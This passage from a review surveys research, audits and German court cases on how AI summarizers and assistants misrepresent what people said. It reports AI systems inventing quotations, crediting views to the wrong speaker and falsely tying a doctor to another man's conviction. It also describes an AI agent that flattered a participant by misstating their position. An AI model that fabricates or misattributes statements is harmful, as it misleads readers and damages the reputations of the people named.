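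Their second measure, the fidelity gap, compares proportions in the conversation with those in the summary. If each party takes half the turns in a call but the customer gets 65% of the statements in the summary, the gap is 0.15, which is about the average for speakers. The gap for the order of events was far larger, at 0.73 out of a maximum of 1. In a dispute, getting the order wrong can make someone's old position look like their current one. If a summary puts Dev's joke after his statement that he is undecided, he will seem to have made up his mind.

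The summaries also overstated negative feeling and left out friendly small talk. In the researchers' example, a customer has a complaint but is pleased with how the agent resolves it, and the summary exaggerates the complaint and understates the customer's satisfaction. In the Japanese restaurant chats, by contrast, the summaries made people seem more positive than they were. There may be no general rule about the direction of the bias, except that summaries of conversations about problems tend to emphasize the problems.

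A prompt listing the specific things the models had been leaving out raised average coverage across nine models by 3.6 percentage points, whereas the request for equal attention in the Parliament study had not helped. Most of the new summaries were longer, which explains some of the gain, but GPT-4.1-mini improved by 1.5 points at almost the same length. An AI judge of overall quality rated the improved summaries lower than the originals, so a developer relying on that judge would have rejected the better prompt.

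### Small models and French political debates

Some organizations can't send confidential recordings to an outside company and have to run a small model on their own computers. Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on French political debates in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*. To imitate their company's transcripts, they removed the speakers' names from the start of each turn, took out punctuation and capitals, and added mistakes typical of speech recognition.

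The best model was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained further on debates with human-written summaries. It identified every speaker in 48.3% of the debates. Mistral-7B, which received step-by-step instructions instead of extra training, did so in 17.2%. In about another 17%, Mistral's summary covered only one participant.

Besides those omissions, the researchers found misattributions when they tried the models on five real debates from their company. The DeepSeek model sometimes made up exchanges or credited quotations to politicians from its training debates who hadn't taken part. Five debates are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, a parliament or broadcaster might naturally try extra training on past debates, and that training evidently taught this model who tends to appear in debates as well as how to summarize them.

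Even a person would have had trouble with these transcripts, because the names had been removed. The results are better evidence of what happens when speaker labels are missing than of how well AI summarizes French politics.

### Error rates across many models

The broadest comparison is OmniCSEval, a benchmark from *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). It covers 28 models and 1,800 conversations, from chats between friends to long meetings. Software splits each summary into single facts and checks them against the conversation. Faithfulness is the share of those facts that the conversation supports, and completeness is the share of the conversation's key facts that appear in the summary.

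In the 300 meetings, which had eight speakers on average, the models were usually accurate but left a great deal out:

| Model | Faithfulness in meetings | Completeness in meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 36.5% |

Models that reason step by step before answering included more of the key facts but were no more accurate. Across all conversations, DeepSeek-R1 included 71.7% of the key facts, compared with 60.1% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Its faithfulness was slightly lower, at 95.7% against 96.2%. A developer who turns on reasoning should therefore expect summaries to leave out fewer people, but not to make fewer false claims about the people they include.

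These high percentages conflict less with Ramnath's 70.3% than they seem to. The 50,400 summaries contained about 1.1 million facts, or roughly 22 each. GPT-5's overall faithfulness was 96.4%. If its summaries were of average length and the errors were independent, about 55% of them would contain at least one unsupported fact. Judging whole summaries and counting individual facts can therefore give very different results for the same model, and both can be correct.

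OmniCSEval doesn't report how many of the unsupported facts were about who said or wanted something. "The meeting began at six" and "Ben opposes the closure" would each count as one fact. Small differences between models also mean little, because the checking model had a balanced accuracy of 87% against human judgments.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) counts misattributions in AI answers to questions about meetings, not in summaries. It describes a system that writes questions a participant might ask, sees which ones an AI assistant answers badly, then writes more like those. The system ran on 20 transcripts, including eight parliamentary sessions, and found 1,049 failures across three models. In 16.0% of them, the assistant credited something to the wrong speaker. The largest category, at 27.3%, was overconfident paraphrase, which in a dispute could turn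 "I'm leaning towards yes" into "she supports it".

GPT-5.2, the best of the three, failed on 5.2% of the questions. If 16% of its failures were misattributions, it credited the wrong person in fewer than one answer in 100. The true share was probably smaller, since weaker models made this error more often. Because the system was searching for failures, ordinary questions should produce even fewer of these errors.

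Parliamentary sessions produced the fewest failures with all three models, presumably because members take turns and the transcript names them clearly. Informal product-design meetings produced the most, and a quarrel probably resembles these more than a parliamentary session. However, 41% of GPT-5.2's failures on parliamentary transcripts were severe, compared with 22% on design meetings.

### When the transcript names the wrong speaker

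All of these studies check a summary against a transcript and treat the transcript as correct. Online threads come with reliable names, but software has to transcribe a recorded meeting and identify who is speaking. If it identifies the wrong speaker, a summary faithful to the transcript will repeat the error, and comparing the two can't reveal it.

Live transcription often credits speech to the wrong person. He, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, combined Google's speech recognition with a program that matches voices, and ran it on 16 recorded meetings of three or four people. Even excluding overlapping speech, the system misattributed about 22% of what was said. In one case it merged four turns by three people under one name, so one person's question about whether a colleague had annotated his code, and the colleague's answer,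 "Oh yeah", appeared as the words of a third person. Software that works from a finished recording can do better because it can use the whole conversation.

Heated conversations are especially difficult to transcribe because people interrupt each other. In *Who Spoke What When?*, Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026) tested several transcription systems on office meetings with three to seven speakers. They counted a word as wrong if the system transcribed it incorrectly, left it out or attributed it to the wrong speaker. VibeVoice, a system built on a language model, got 13.5% of words wrong when one person was speaking and 44.3% when people spoke over each other. A system that used several microphones and separated the voices before transcribing them got 6.4% and 17.9% wrong, respectively.

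During overlaps, VibeVoice often transcribed only the dominant speaker and dropped short interjections. If Ben says "No, I don't" while Chloe is telling everyone what he wants, the transcript may contain her claim but not his denial. A single wrong word can also reverse a speaker's meaning. One system in the study turned "it is lovely" into "it is not", which is one wrong word out of three in a standard count.

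Numbered speaker labels can also lead to misattribution. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a test of meeting summaries in which the transcripts call people "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on, in the order they first talk. If the software splits the first person into two voices, each new speaker after that gets the wrong number. An organizer who then replaces the numbers with names from the attendance list will attribute most of the meeting to the wrong people.

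A system by He and colleagues lets participants fix such errors during the meeting. Every ten or so utterances, it shows a short summary of who said what. Anyone who spots a mistake can say, for example, that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned a risk. The system then corrects the transcript and saves that stretch of speech as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

This cut the share of speech credited to the wrong person from 22% to about 10%. Splitting up merged blocks brought it down to 17% with no human help. Correcting the names alone did not lower it further. The rest of the drop came from the new voice samples, which prevented later mistakes.

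In that experiment, GPT-4o simulated the participants and had access to the true transcript. When the researchers checked a sample of its corrections by hand, 79% were right. Real people would know what they had said but might not be watching the screen. In a trial with three of the researchers, a spoken correction took a median of 18.5 seconds, which is a long interruption in an argument.

Checking the summary instead of the transcript saves reading, but it can mislead people about where the error is. Researchers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes misreported a correct transcript. Someone who objects to such a summary may be right that they never said what's in it, but the system could respond by changing a transcript that was already correct.

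## Surveys asking people whether a summary represents them

A person named in a summary can catch errors that comparing the summary with a transcript would not reveal, including errors in the transcript itself. They can also explain an ambiguous remark, such as Dev's ambulance joke, if annotators disagree about what it meant.

*An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) describes an AI system that used sensor data to write weekly summaries of an older woman's activities, which she shared with her son. One summary said she had taken a nap on a Monday when she was at the doctor's. The model had apparently guessed this from some recorded motion and her regular schedule. Her son could have studied the same data and made the same mistake. This error was about what she did, but a model makes the same kind of error about what someone thinks when it fills in their usual opinion.

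People may approve an inaccurate summary because it flatters them, or reject an accurate one because it embarrasses them.

### Why people approve of wrong descriptions

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), GPT-5 wrote descriptions of 12 people in the UK from their survey answers. Each person then corrected their description in an interview. Several toned down the praise, and one objected to the phrase "in mid-life", though it may well have been accurate. An AI agent used the corrected descriptions to answer questions about home energy on each person's behalf.

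One participant wanted discounted energy for struggling households to depend on the time of day, partly so that people wouldn't sit watching television all day. The agent instead stressed how hard it would be for these households to change their habits. The participant was delighted and said the agent had "captured everything that I would want". Fell suggests that people may judge an agent by how they would like to see themselves.

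The agent may also have changed the participant's mind. If so, the new view became part of their stated position, but it was still an inaccurate account of what they had said before.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Yet when Fell gave the participants and their agents new questions, their answers only sometimes matched. The agents never chose "neither", as people sometimes did, and they gave more "strong" answers and resembled each other more than the people did. The participants never saw this comparison. Twelve people are too few for reliable percentages. Fell also points out that opinions on unfamiliar topics shift from day to day, so the agents didn't cause all of the mismatch.

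Nobody can detect this kind of sameness by checking only their own summary. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where AI agents write opinions in their users' names. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, though each user might have found their own opinion acceptable.

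Vague descriptions also get undeserved approval because people accept general statements as personal descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. "Ben wants the council to listen to residents" would probably satisfy everyone on the street. A useful control is to show people a text written for somebody else. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, did this with simulated people, who rated how well policies represented them and gave their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 and another group's 3.97. If real people rate summaries similarly, a rating of 4 is weak evidence that a summary captured their view in particular.

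Satisfaction also differs from accuracy. Anthis and colleagues also had AI agents interview 746 Americans and argue for them in a discussion about dividing a budget for AI safety. Participants generally agreed that their agent was accurate and said nothing they wouldn't say. They still preferred speaking for themselves, by 7.6 to 6.9 out of 10, and their views of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of that difference. People whose agents argued more assertively liked being represented more. A satisfaction score therefore partly measures how assertively the agent argued, which isn't a summarizer's job.

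### A survey of 4,500 people

In a much larger study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) put ten questions to 3,000 Americans, 300 per question. The questions included whether the government should accept more refugees and how people would change the tipping system. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of groups of ten or more answers.

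Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four scales:

| Scale | What the rater judged |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it contains |
| Neutrality | Whether it gives a balanced and unbiased view |
| Policy approval | Whether policymakers should use it to make decisions |

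They also compared it with another summary on the same question. The researchers call the whole collection DeliberationBank.

The raters were not the people whose comments were summarized. Someone who wants to abolish tipping might give an accurate summary a low rating because none of the ten people summarized wanted that. The model never saw the raters' own words, so it could not have misreported them. The prompt also asked for an overall summary of the comments, not an account of who said what. These ratings therefore show how well a summary of other people's opinions happens to cover the rater's own. Studies of AI mediators also collect ratings, but of statements that a whole group is supposed to accept.

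### Predicting the ratings with a model

To compare 18 summarizers on thousands of opinions without needing an enormous number of raters, Zhu's team trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the 4,500 human judgements. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, the model predicts the scores that person would give the summary.

On the remaining 900 judgements, the judge's scores had an overall correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher score about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing.

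The best general-purpose model that the team tried as a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only about 0.20 overall. General-purpose models did better when the prompt included five worked examples:

| Judge | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
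| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

On representativeness, the specially trained DeliberationJudge scored only 0.08 higher than GPT-5, and some of that gain may come from familiarity with the ten questions. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its rank correlation with people's judgments fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. A council that used it on a thread about closing a street would probably get correlations closer to the lower figures. The general-purpose models' scores come from the original ten questions, so it isn't clear which judge would do better on a new one.

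DeliberationJudge is also unproven as a way of ranking summarizers by representativeness. Its ranking of the five models that people had rated correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, but with only five models, a random order would do at least as well about one time in six.

Newer general-purpose models still seem to struggle with this sort of rating. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score legal reasoning about human rights cases. Their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three human annotators. But the annotators barely agreed with each other about how comprehensive an answer was, so no judge could have matched their average closely. On the simpler task of labeling whether something occurred, the models matched people 96% to 98% of the time.

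AI judges also do better when they compare two specific claims. In *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI-written feedback on proposed US regulations, a model judged whether pairs of claims agreed. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the model's answers agreed with it on 86.5% of them. The model was least consistent when it labelled claims as opposing, which is the label needed to detect reversals. Even so, asking an AI judge whether a claim matches Ben's message looks more promising than asking it how well represented Ben would feel.

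### How much worse minority opinions fare

The 18 summarizers had similar overall scores, from 0.55 for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. DeliberationJudge's scores run from 0 to 1, which corresponds to −1 to 7 on the original scale. The researchers had extended that scale beyond the usual 1 to 5 to fit in the comparisons between summaries. A difference of 0.01 is therefore 0.08 of a rating point, and the best model would get roughly 4.0 out of 5 and the worst 3.4.

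To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on Donald Trump's tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked everyone whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who said yes as the minority. Each summary covered all 1,000 opinions on its question. Every model scored lower on representativeness for minority opinions than for the rest:

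| Groups compared | Gap on the 0-to-1 scale | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Minority and others, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Minority and others, AI in people's lives | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Random groups | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

A gap of 0.64 points is equivalent to nearly two-thirds of the minority rating the summary one point lower, for example "neutral" instead of "slightly good". It is slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst summarizers, although that difference is an average across all four scales. The gap on the AI question is equivalent to about one person in six giving a rating one point lower. That would be hard to notice in any single summary, but it could matter if a government used such summaries for every consultation.

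Zhu and colleagues think the tariff gap was larger because fewer people considered themselves a minority on that question, which made their opinions easier to overlook. Two questions are too few to confirm this, especially since one offered two sides and the other was open-ended.

DeliberationJudge predicted all of these scores, and nobody asked the 2,000 people whether the summaries represented them. The gaps between random groups are tiny, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the judge could still be biased, for example by giving low scores to opinions with unusual wording. The true gaps could also be larger than those in the table, because a model trained on noisy ratings tends to predict scores near the average, which makes groups look more alike.

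The gap may not need to be zero. If one person in ten holds a view, a proportionate summary will give it less space, so those who hold it will find fewer of their own reasons there, even if the summary states the main ones correctly.

It is also uncertain who belongs to the minority. The March 2026 version of the paper defines the minority in two ways, and the two groups barely overlap. One reason may be that people who call themselves a minority are guessing what the rest of the country thinks, and such guesses are often wrong. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Someone could hold the most common opinion in the survey and still feel outnumbered. Improving a summarizer for people who feel outnumbered might therefore not help those whose opinions are actually uncommon.

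### Does the order of the comments matter?

The March 2026 version of the study by Zhu's team includes a test, in an appendix, of whether summaries depend on the order in which the model receives the comments, and it found no effect. Enríquez and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that order matters, although Jiaxin Pei and Alex Pentland worked on both papers. The citation is no longer reliable, because it apparently repeats a claim from the introduction to an earlier version, which lists sensitivity to order among the findings but describes no experiment on it.

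This is compatible with the strong effect of speaking order that Cunningham and colleagues found in parliamentary debates. A politician's speech may contain arguments that nobody else makes, but when 300 people answer the same question, many say nearly the same thing. If a model neglects comments in the middle of the list, the summary may still include those opinions because similar comments appear near the start.

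### Telling an omission from a false claim

A low representativeness score doesn't show what went wrong. The bad summary of the street thread left Amara out and reversed Ben's position. If a survey asked them how well it reflected their perspectives, both might answer 1 out of 5, although fixing the summary would mean adding a sentence for Amara and removing a false one about Ben.

Some errors combine the two. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examines AI summaries of interviews about people's lives. One man described early success at school and then an addiction connected to his family. The summary left out the success and said that his entire life had revolved around addiction, so the omission produced a false claim. Another summary read part of an interview as showing "hatred for white people", which the paper says misrepresents the interviewee. This is an imputed implication, and adding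 more of the interview to the summary wouldn't remove it.

Surveys could separate these problems by asking two questions: "Does the summary leave out anything important about your view?" and "Does it say you hold a view that you didn't express?" Anthis and colleagues asked something close to the second question, whether an agent had said things the participant wouldn't say. Their version is more lenient, because Ben might gladly say that bus drivers deserve higher pay, but a summary that reported him as saying so would still be wrong if he hadn't said it.

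*Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) asked each of 26 participants whether any of five AI rewrites of requirements they had expressed had lost information. Twenty said none had. One of the others said a rewrite had missed the core of the requirement, while another objected only to changed wording. This is the right sort of question to ask, but the participants weren't arguing with anyone, and an AI rewriting one person's text can't confuse it with someone else's.

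No 2026 study seems to have asked people in a real dispute to mark the false claims in a summary of what they said. Such a study would need an independent reader to compare each marked claim with the thread, since people may mark a claim that is accurate but unflattering. If Chloe marked "Chloe accuses Ben of wanting to keep driving" as false, the reader would find her accusation in the thread and not count the claim as an error. The study could only count errors, because whether participants' corrections improve a summary is a separate question.

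## Audits of AI assistants in public use, and court cases

Most people named in an AI answer never see it, so they can't object to it. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check such answers in one of the largest audits of this kind, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

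The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, but that figure covers more than false claims. It also includes poor sourcing, missing context, opinions presented as facts and comments added by the assistant. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, which includes answers with no links. Only 20% of the answers had significant inaccuracies, so an answer could report everyone's views correctly and still count towards the 45%.

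### False and altered quotations

Quotations are a better guide to how assistants treat what people said. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with it:

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant problems | Minor problems | No problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% |
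| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% |

In the remaining cases the journalists couldn't tell. These are shares of answers, so an answer with one bad quotation out of five counts the same as an answer with five. Gemini's result may also look worse than it should, because the journalists had to judge whether each quotation matched its cited source, and 42% of Gemini's answers linked to no specific source.

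In one case, ChatGPT attributed a quotation to Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky that came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then the country's economy minister. She had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", and the article ChatGPT cited named her correctly. Zelensky may well have agreed with her, but he hadn't said so in that article. A program that only searched the article for the quoted words would have missed the error, because the words were there.

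ChatGPT also quoted Justin Trudeau, the former Canadian prime minister, as calling Donald Trump's tariffs a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's journalist thought the mistake probably came from those reports. ChatGPT kept Trudeau's stance but put quotation marks around what seems to be a reporter's paraphrase.

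The worst example comes from a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, England. Perplexity's answer included quotations attributed to the Unite union and the city council that the BBC couldn't find in the cited articles or anywhere else. It also misquoted Unite's leader, Sharon Graham, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which is milder but leaves her position much the same. The invented quotation in which the council claims to have taken measures to support the affected workers could do more harm. A striker who read it might accuse the council of lying about something it apparently never said.

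### Views credited to the wrong source

Assistants also made mistakes when they paraphrased. The journalists found that 6% of all answers had significant problems with separating opinion from fact or with attributing opinions. Copilot, for instance, took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact. The bad summary of the street thread did the same with Chloe's accusation.

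Gemini listed SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. SVT had reported other people's criticism, and it objected strongly to the suggestion that it shared their view. ChatGPT claimed that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about Hungary and cited a Swiss broadcaster's article, but the article described the EU as reluctant to criticize Hungary.

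When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

The prompts may have encouraged some of these errors. Each asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Over half of Gemini's answers made sourcing claims that were wrong or that nobody could verify. Without such a request, assistants would presumably misattribute fewer statements to broadcasters. The request seems less likely to have caused the errors about Zelensky and Trudeau.

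### Are the assistants improving?

The BBC had done a smaller study of its own with answers from December 2024. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237 about six months later, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, the most encouraging change for people whose opinions get reported. The comparison has no separate figure for quotations.

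The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the real improvement may be larger. But the second round may also have been easier, because the BBC had to choose its questions further in advance and so included fewer breaking stories, which assistants are known to struggle with.

A newer test covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The start-up Oumi ran it for a newspaper, and JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* gives a second-hand account. Over 4,326 searches, accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But among the accurate answers, the share without proper support from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both accurate and supported therefore fell from about 54% of all answers to 40%.

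That is a problem for anyone who checks an answer through its links. But the test used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, each with one right answer, so it provides little evidence about attributed views.

### Limits of the audit

The choice of questions has a large effect on the rates. 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organizers weren't trying to trip up the assistants; they took 30 questions from real searches and favoured those that most of the broadcasters had covered. An audit of only contested questions would probably have found more errors.

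Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from reading their websites but lifted the blocks for the study. In everyday use, an assistant may have to rely on worse sources.

The raters also worked for the organizations whose content the assistants were tested on. Those organizations want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, so they have a reason to publicize errors. Hiding the assistants' names would stop a journalist from favouring one of them, but not from being harsh on all four. Each broadcaster did review every significant issue its journalists had marked, which should have removed many false alarms but wouldn't have found errors the journalists missed.

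The share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the broadcasters' evaluations. Each evaluation covered about 118 answers, so chance alone would produce a range of roughly 36% to 54%. The rest of the variation must come from differences in how well the assistants handled each language and its sources or in how strict the journalists were, and the study can't separate the two. The rate of significant quotation problems ranged from 2% to 25%, but each evaluation had only about 46 answers containing quotations, so chance could explain most of that range. These rates therefore don't show that assistants misquote people more in some languages than in others.

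The products have also changed since then. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so today's rates could be quite different. Even an unchanged product may answer the same question differently the next time. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, noted in a case about perfume imitations that Google's AI features write a new text for every search, so nobody can be sure of reproducing an answer. An audit can estimate how often errors occur, but it can't establish what an assistant told a particular user about a particular person. For that, someone has to save the answer when it appears, as people who sue an AI company must do.

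### A doctor and another man's conviction

In August 2026, a colleague of a German doctor searched Google for the doctor's name and the German word for being suspended from work. AI Mode, the part of Google's search that writes full replies, produced the answer. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the answer stated that the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and accepted a six-figure settlement. None of this was true of him. AI Mode had apparently combined his name with reports about another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles it linked to never mentioned the doctor.

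In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, Forrester (2026) calls this "entity conflation" because each fact may be true of somebody. It is the same kind of error as attributing Chloe's words to Ben, but with far worse consequences.

The doctor wrote to Google on the day he found out, but Google declined to act, and a lawyer's letter didn't change that. On 24 September, less than four weeks after the search, the regional court in Aachen issued an interim injunction, a fast provisional order, banning the three versions of the text he had complained about. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the grounds were that whether someone has a conviction is a matter of fact that a court can test, and that the false claims violated the doctor's general right of personality, which protects dignity and reputation in German law.

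The court added that Google could easily have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which the court thought would have identified the error. That method seems unreliable in general, since chatbots sometimes accept objections that are wrong. Comparing the answer with the linked articles would have been a safer test, and would have revealed the error in this case.

### Whose statement is an AI answer?

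The Aachen court relied on a May 2026 judgment by a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026). Two related publishing companies had sued over AI Overviews that linked them to subscription traps and other dubious practices. The AI had mixed them up with unrelated firms. One source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't concern the publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for its results only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich court decided that this rule didn't apply to the AI overview, which had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement. It also pointed out that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages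 had never made the claims.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and check. The court replied that a statement doesn't become lawful just because readers could discover it is false. The overview was complete in itself and gave them no reason to look further. The court added that the feature wouldn't be much use if everyone had to check every link.

By then Google's overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious firm. The court still granted most of the injunction, because Google hadn't given a binding promise and the old claims might return. The case was on appeal in June 2026, according to the international law firm DLA Piper (2026), so a higher court may decide differently.

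### When a denial was enough

A year before the Aachen order, a regional court in Hamburg ruled on a post by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok had written that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging, the account's operator had to provide evidence for it. The operator offered none, so the court treated the claim as untrue and banned it.

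A denial doesn't normally settle whether a group receives public money, because that is a matter of record. The denial was enough in this case because the court placed the burden of proof on the operator.

The Hamburg court also rejected the idea that nobody takes a chatbot's posts as factual. Grok advertised its statements as based on facts, which would make users trust them more. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law bars a related defense, so companies can't argue in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

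### Would the same rules protect an opinion?

All three German cases were about what somebody had done, not what they thought. But LG München I notes that factual claims can include claims about a person's state of mind, so "Ben wants to keep driving" might count as one. Damage to reputation was central in all three cases, and wanting to drive is not disgraceful, so the cases don't settle how a court would treat a false but harmless account of someone's opinion.

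The Munich judgment is clearer about what readers infer. The publishers asked the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court refused because the overviews had never stated this, and at most it was a judgment readers might form themselves. It would ban an unstated claim only if it was a claim of fact and the text left readers no other conclusion. This is close to Camp's view that speakers can't disown an insinuation once their words have no other reasonable interpretation. If a summary mentioned only that Ben drives to work and objects to the timing, readers might decide that he is selfish, but under this rule he couldn't get that implication banned.

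## Experiments with AI mediators

An AI mediator can show a draft to the people it describes and rewrite it if they object, whereas people misdescribed by a search answer usually find out after others have read it. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK and published the results in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

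The machine writes a group statement on behalf of everyone in the discussion that is meant to be acceptable to all of them. Because these statements often contain the words "we believe", they can attribute one view to several people.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The participants never talk to each other. Groups of about five people spend roughly 15 minutes on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?":

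1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A program counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the group gets the top one back.
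6. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The machine then produces revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.
7. Everyone chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The first model was trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. Both were therefore trained on whether people approved of a statement, which isn't the same as whether it described them correctly.

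### An election that a dissenter loses

Suppose Amara, Ben and Chloe use the machine to discuss their street, and Chloe turns out to support the closure. To keep things small, the machine writes only three candidates:

- **Summer:** "We want the street closed this summer."
- **Review:** "We want the street closed, and the council should look into the buses."
- **Buses first:** "We want the street closed once the bus route has moved."

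The second model predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Summer | Review | Buses first |
| Chloe | Summer | Review | Buses first |
| Ben | Buses first | Review | Summer |

The machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats each of the others wins. The method also resolves cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. "Summer" beats both of its rivals by two votes to one, so it wins even though Ben ranked it last and nobody ranked "Review" last. The winning statement says that "we", including Ben, want something he has rejected in writing. A statement that more than half the group ranks first will always win, however low the others rank it.

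Suppose the model has predicted Chloe's ranking wrongly, and she would really put "Review" first and "Summer" second. With her true ranking, "Review" beats "Summer" with votes from Chloe and Ben, and beats "Buses first" with votes from Chloe and Amara. So a wrong prediction about Chloe can remove Ben's concern from the statement.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the risk that the model will be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest showing participants the model's predictions so they can correct them, and asking clarifying questions when the model is unsure.

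Participants can limit the damage by voting, though they can only choose among the statements they see. Ben can also write a critique, after which the machine might produce "Most of us want the street closed this summer, but one of us would wait until the bus route has moved." This statement represents all three people accurately, but it can't win unless Amara or Chloe votes for it.

Losing such elections could matter more in large groups. The 2026 paper describes a hypothetical case with 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among tables in clusters of ten, and finally among the clusters. If two people at every table shared Ben's condition, they could lose at every table, and the final statement might not mention a condition that 200 residents hold. Tessler and colleagues argue that this method would be easier to check because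 people could inspect the statements at each level. They are right, but people would notice the missing condition only if they compared the tables' statements with the original opinions.

### What the experiments found

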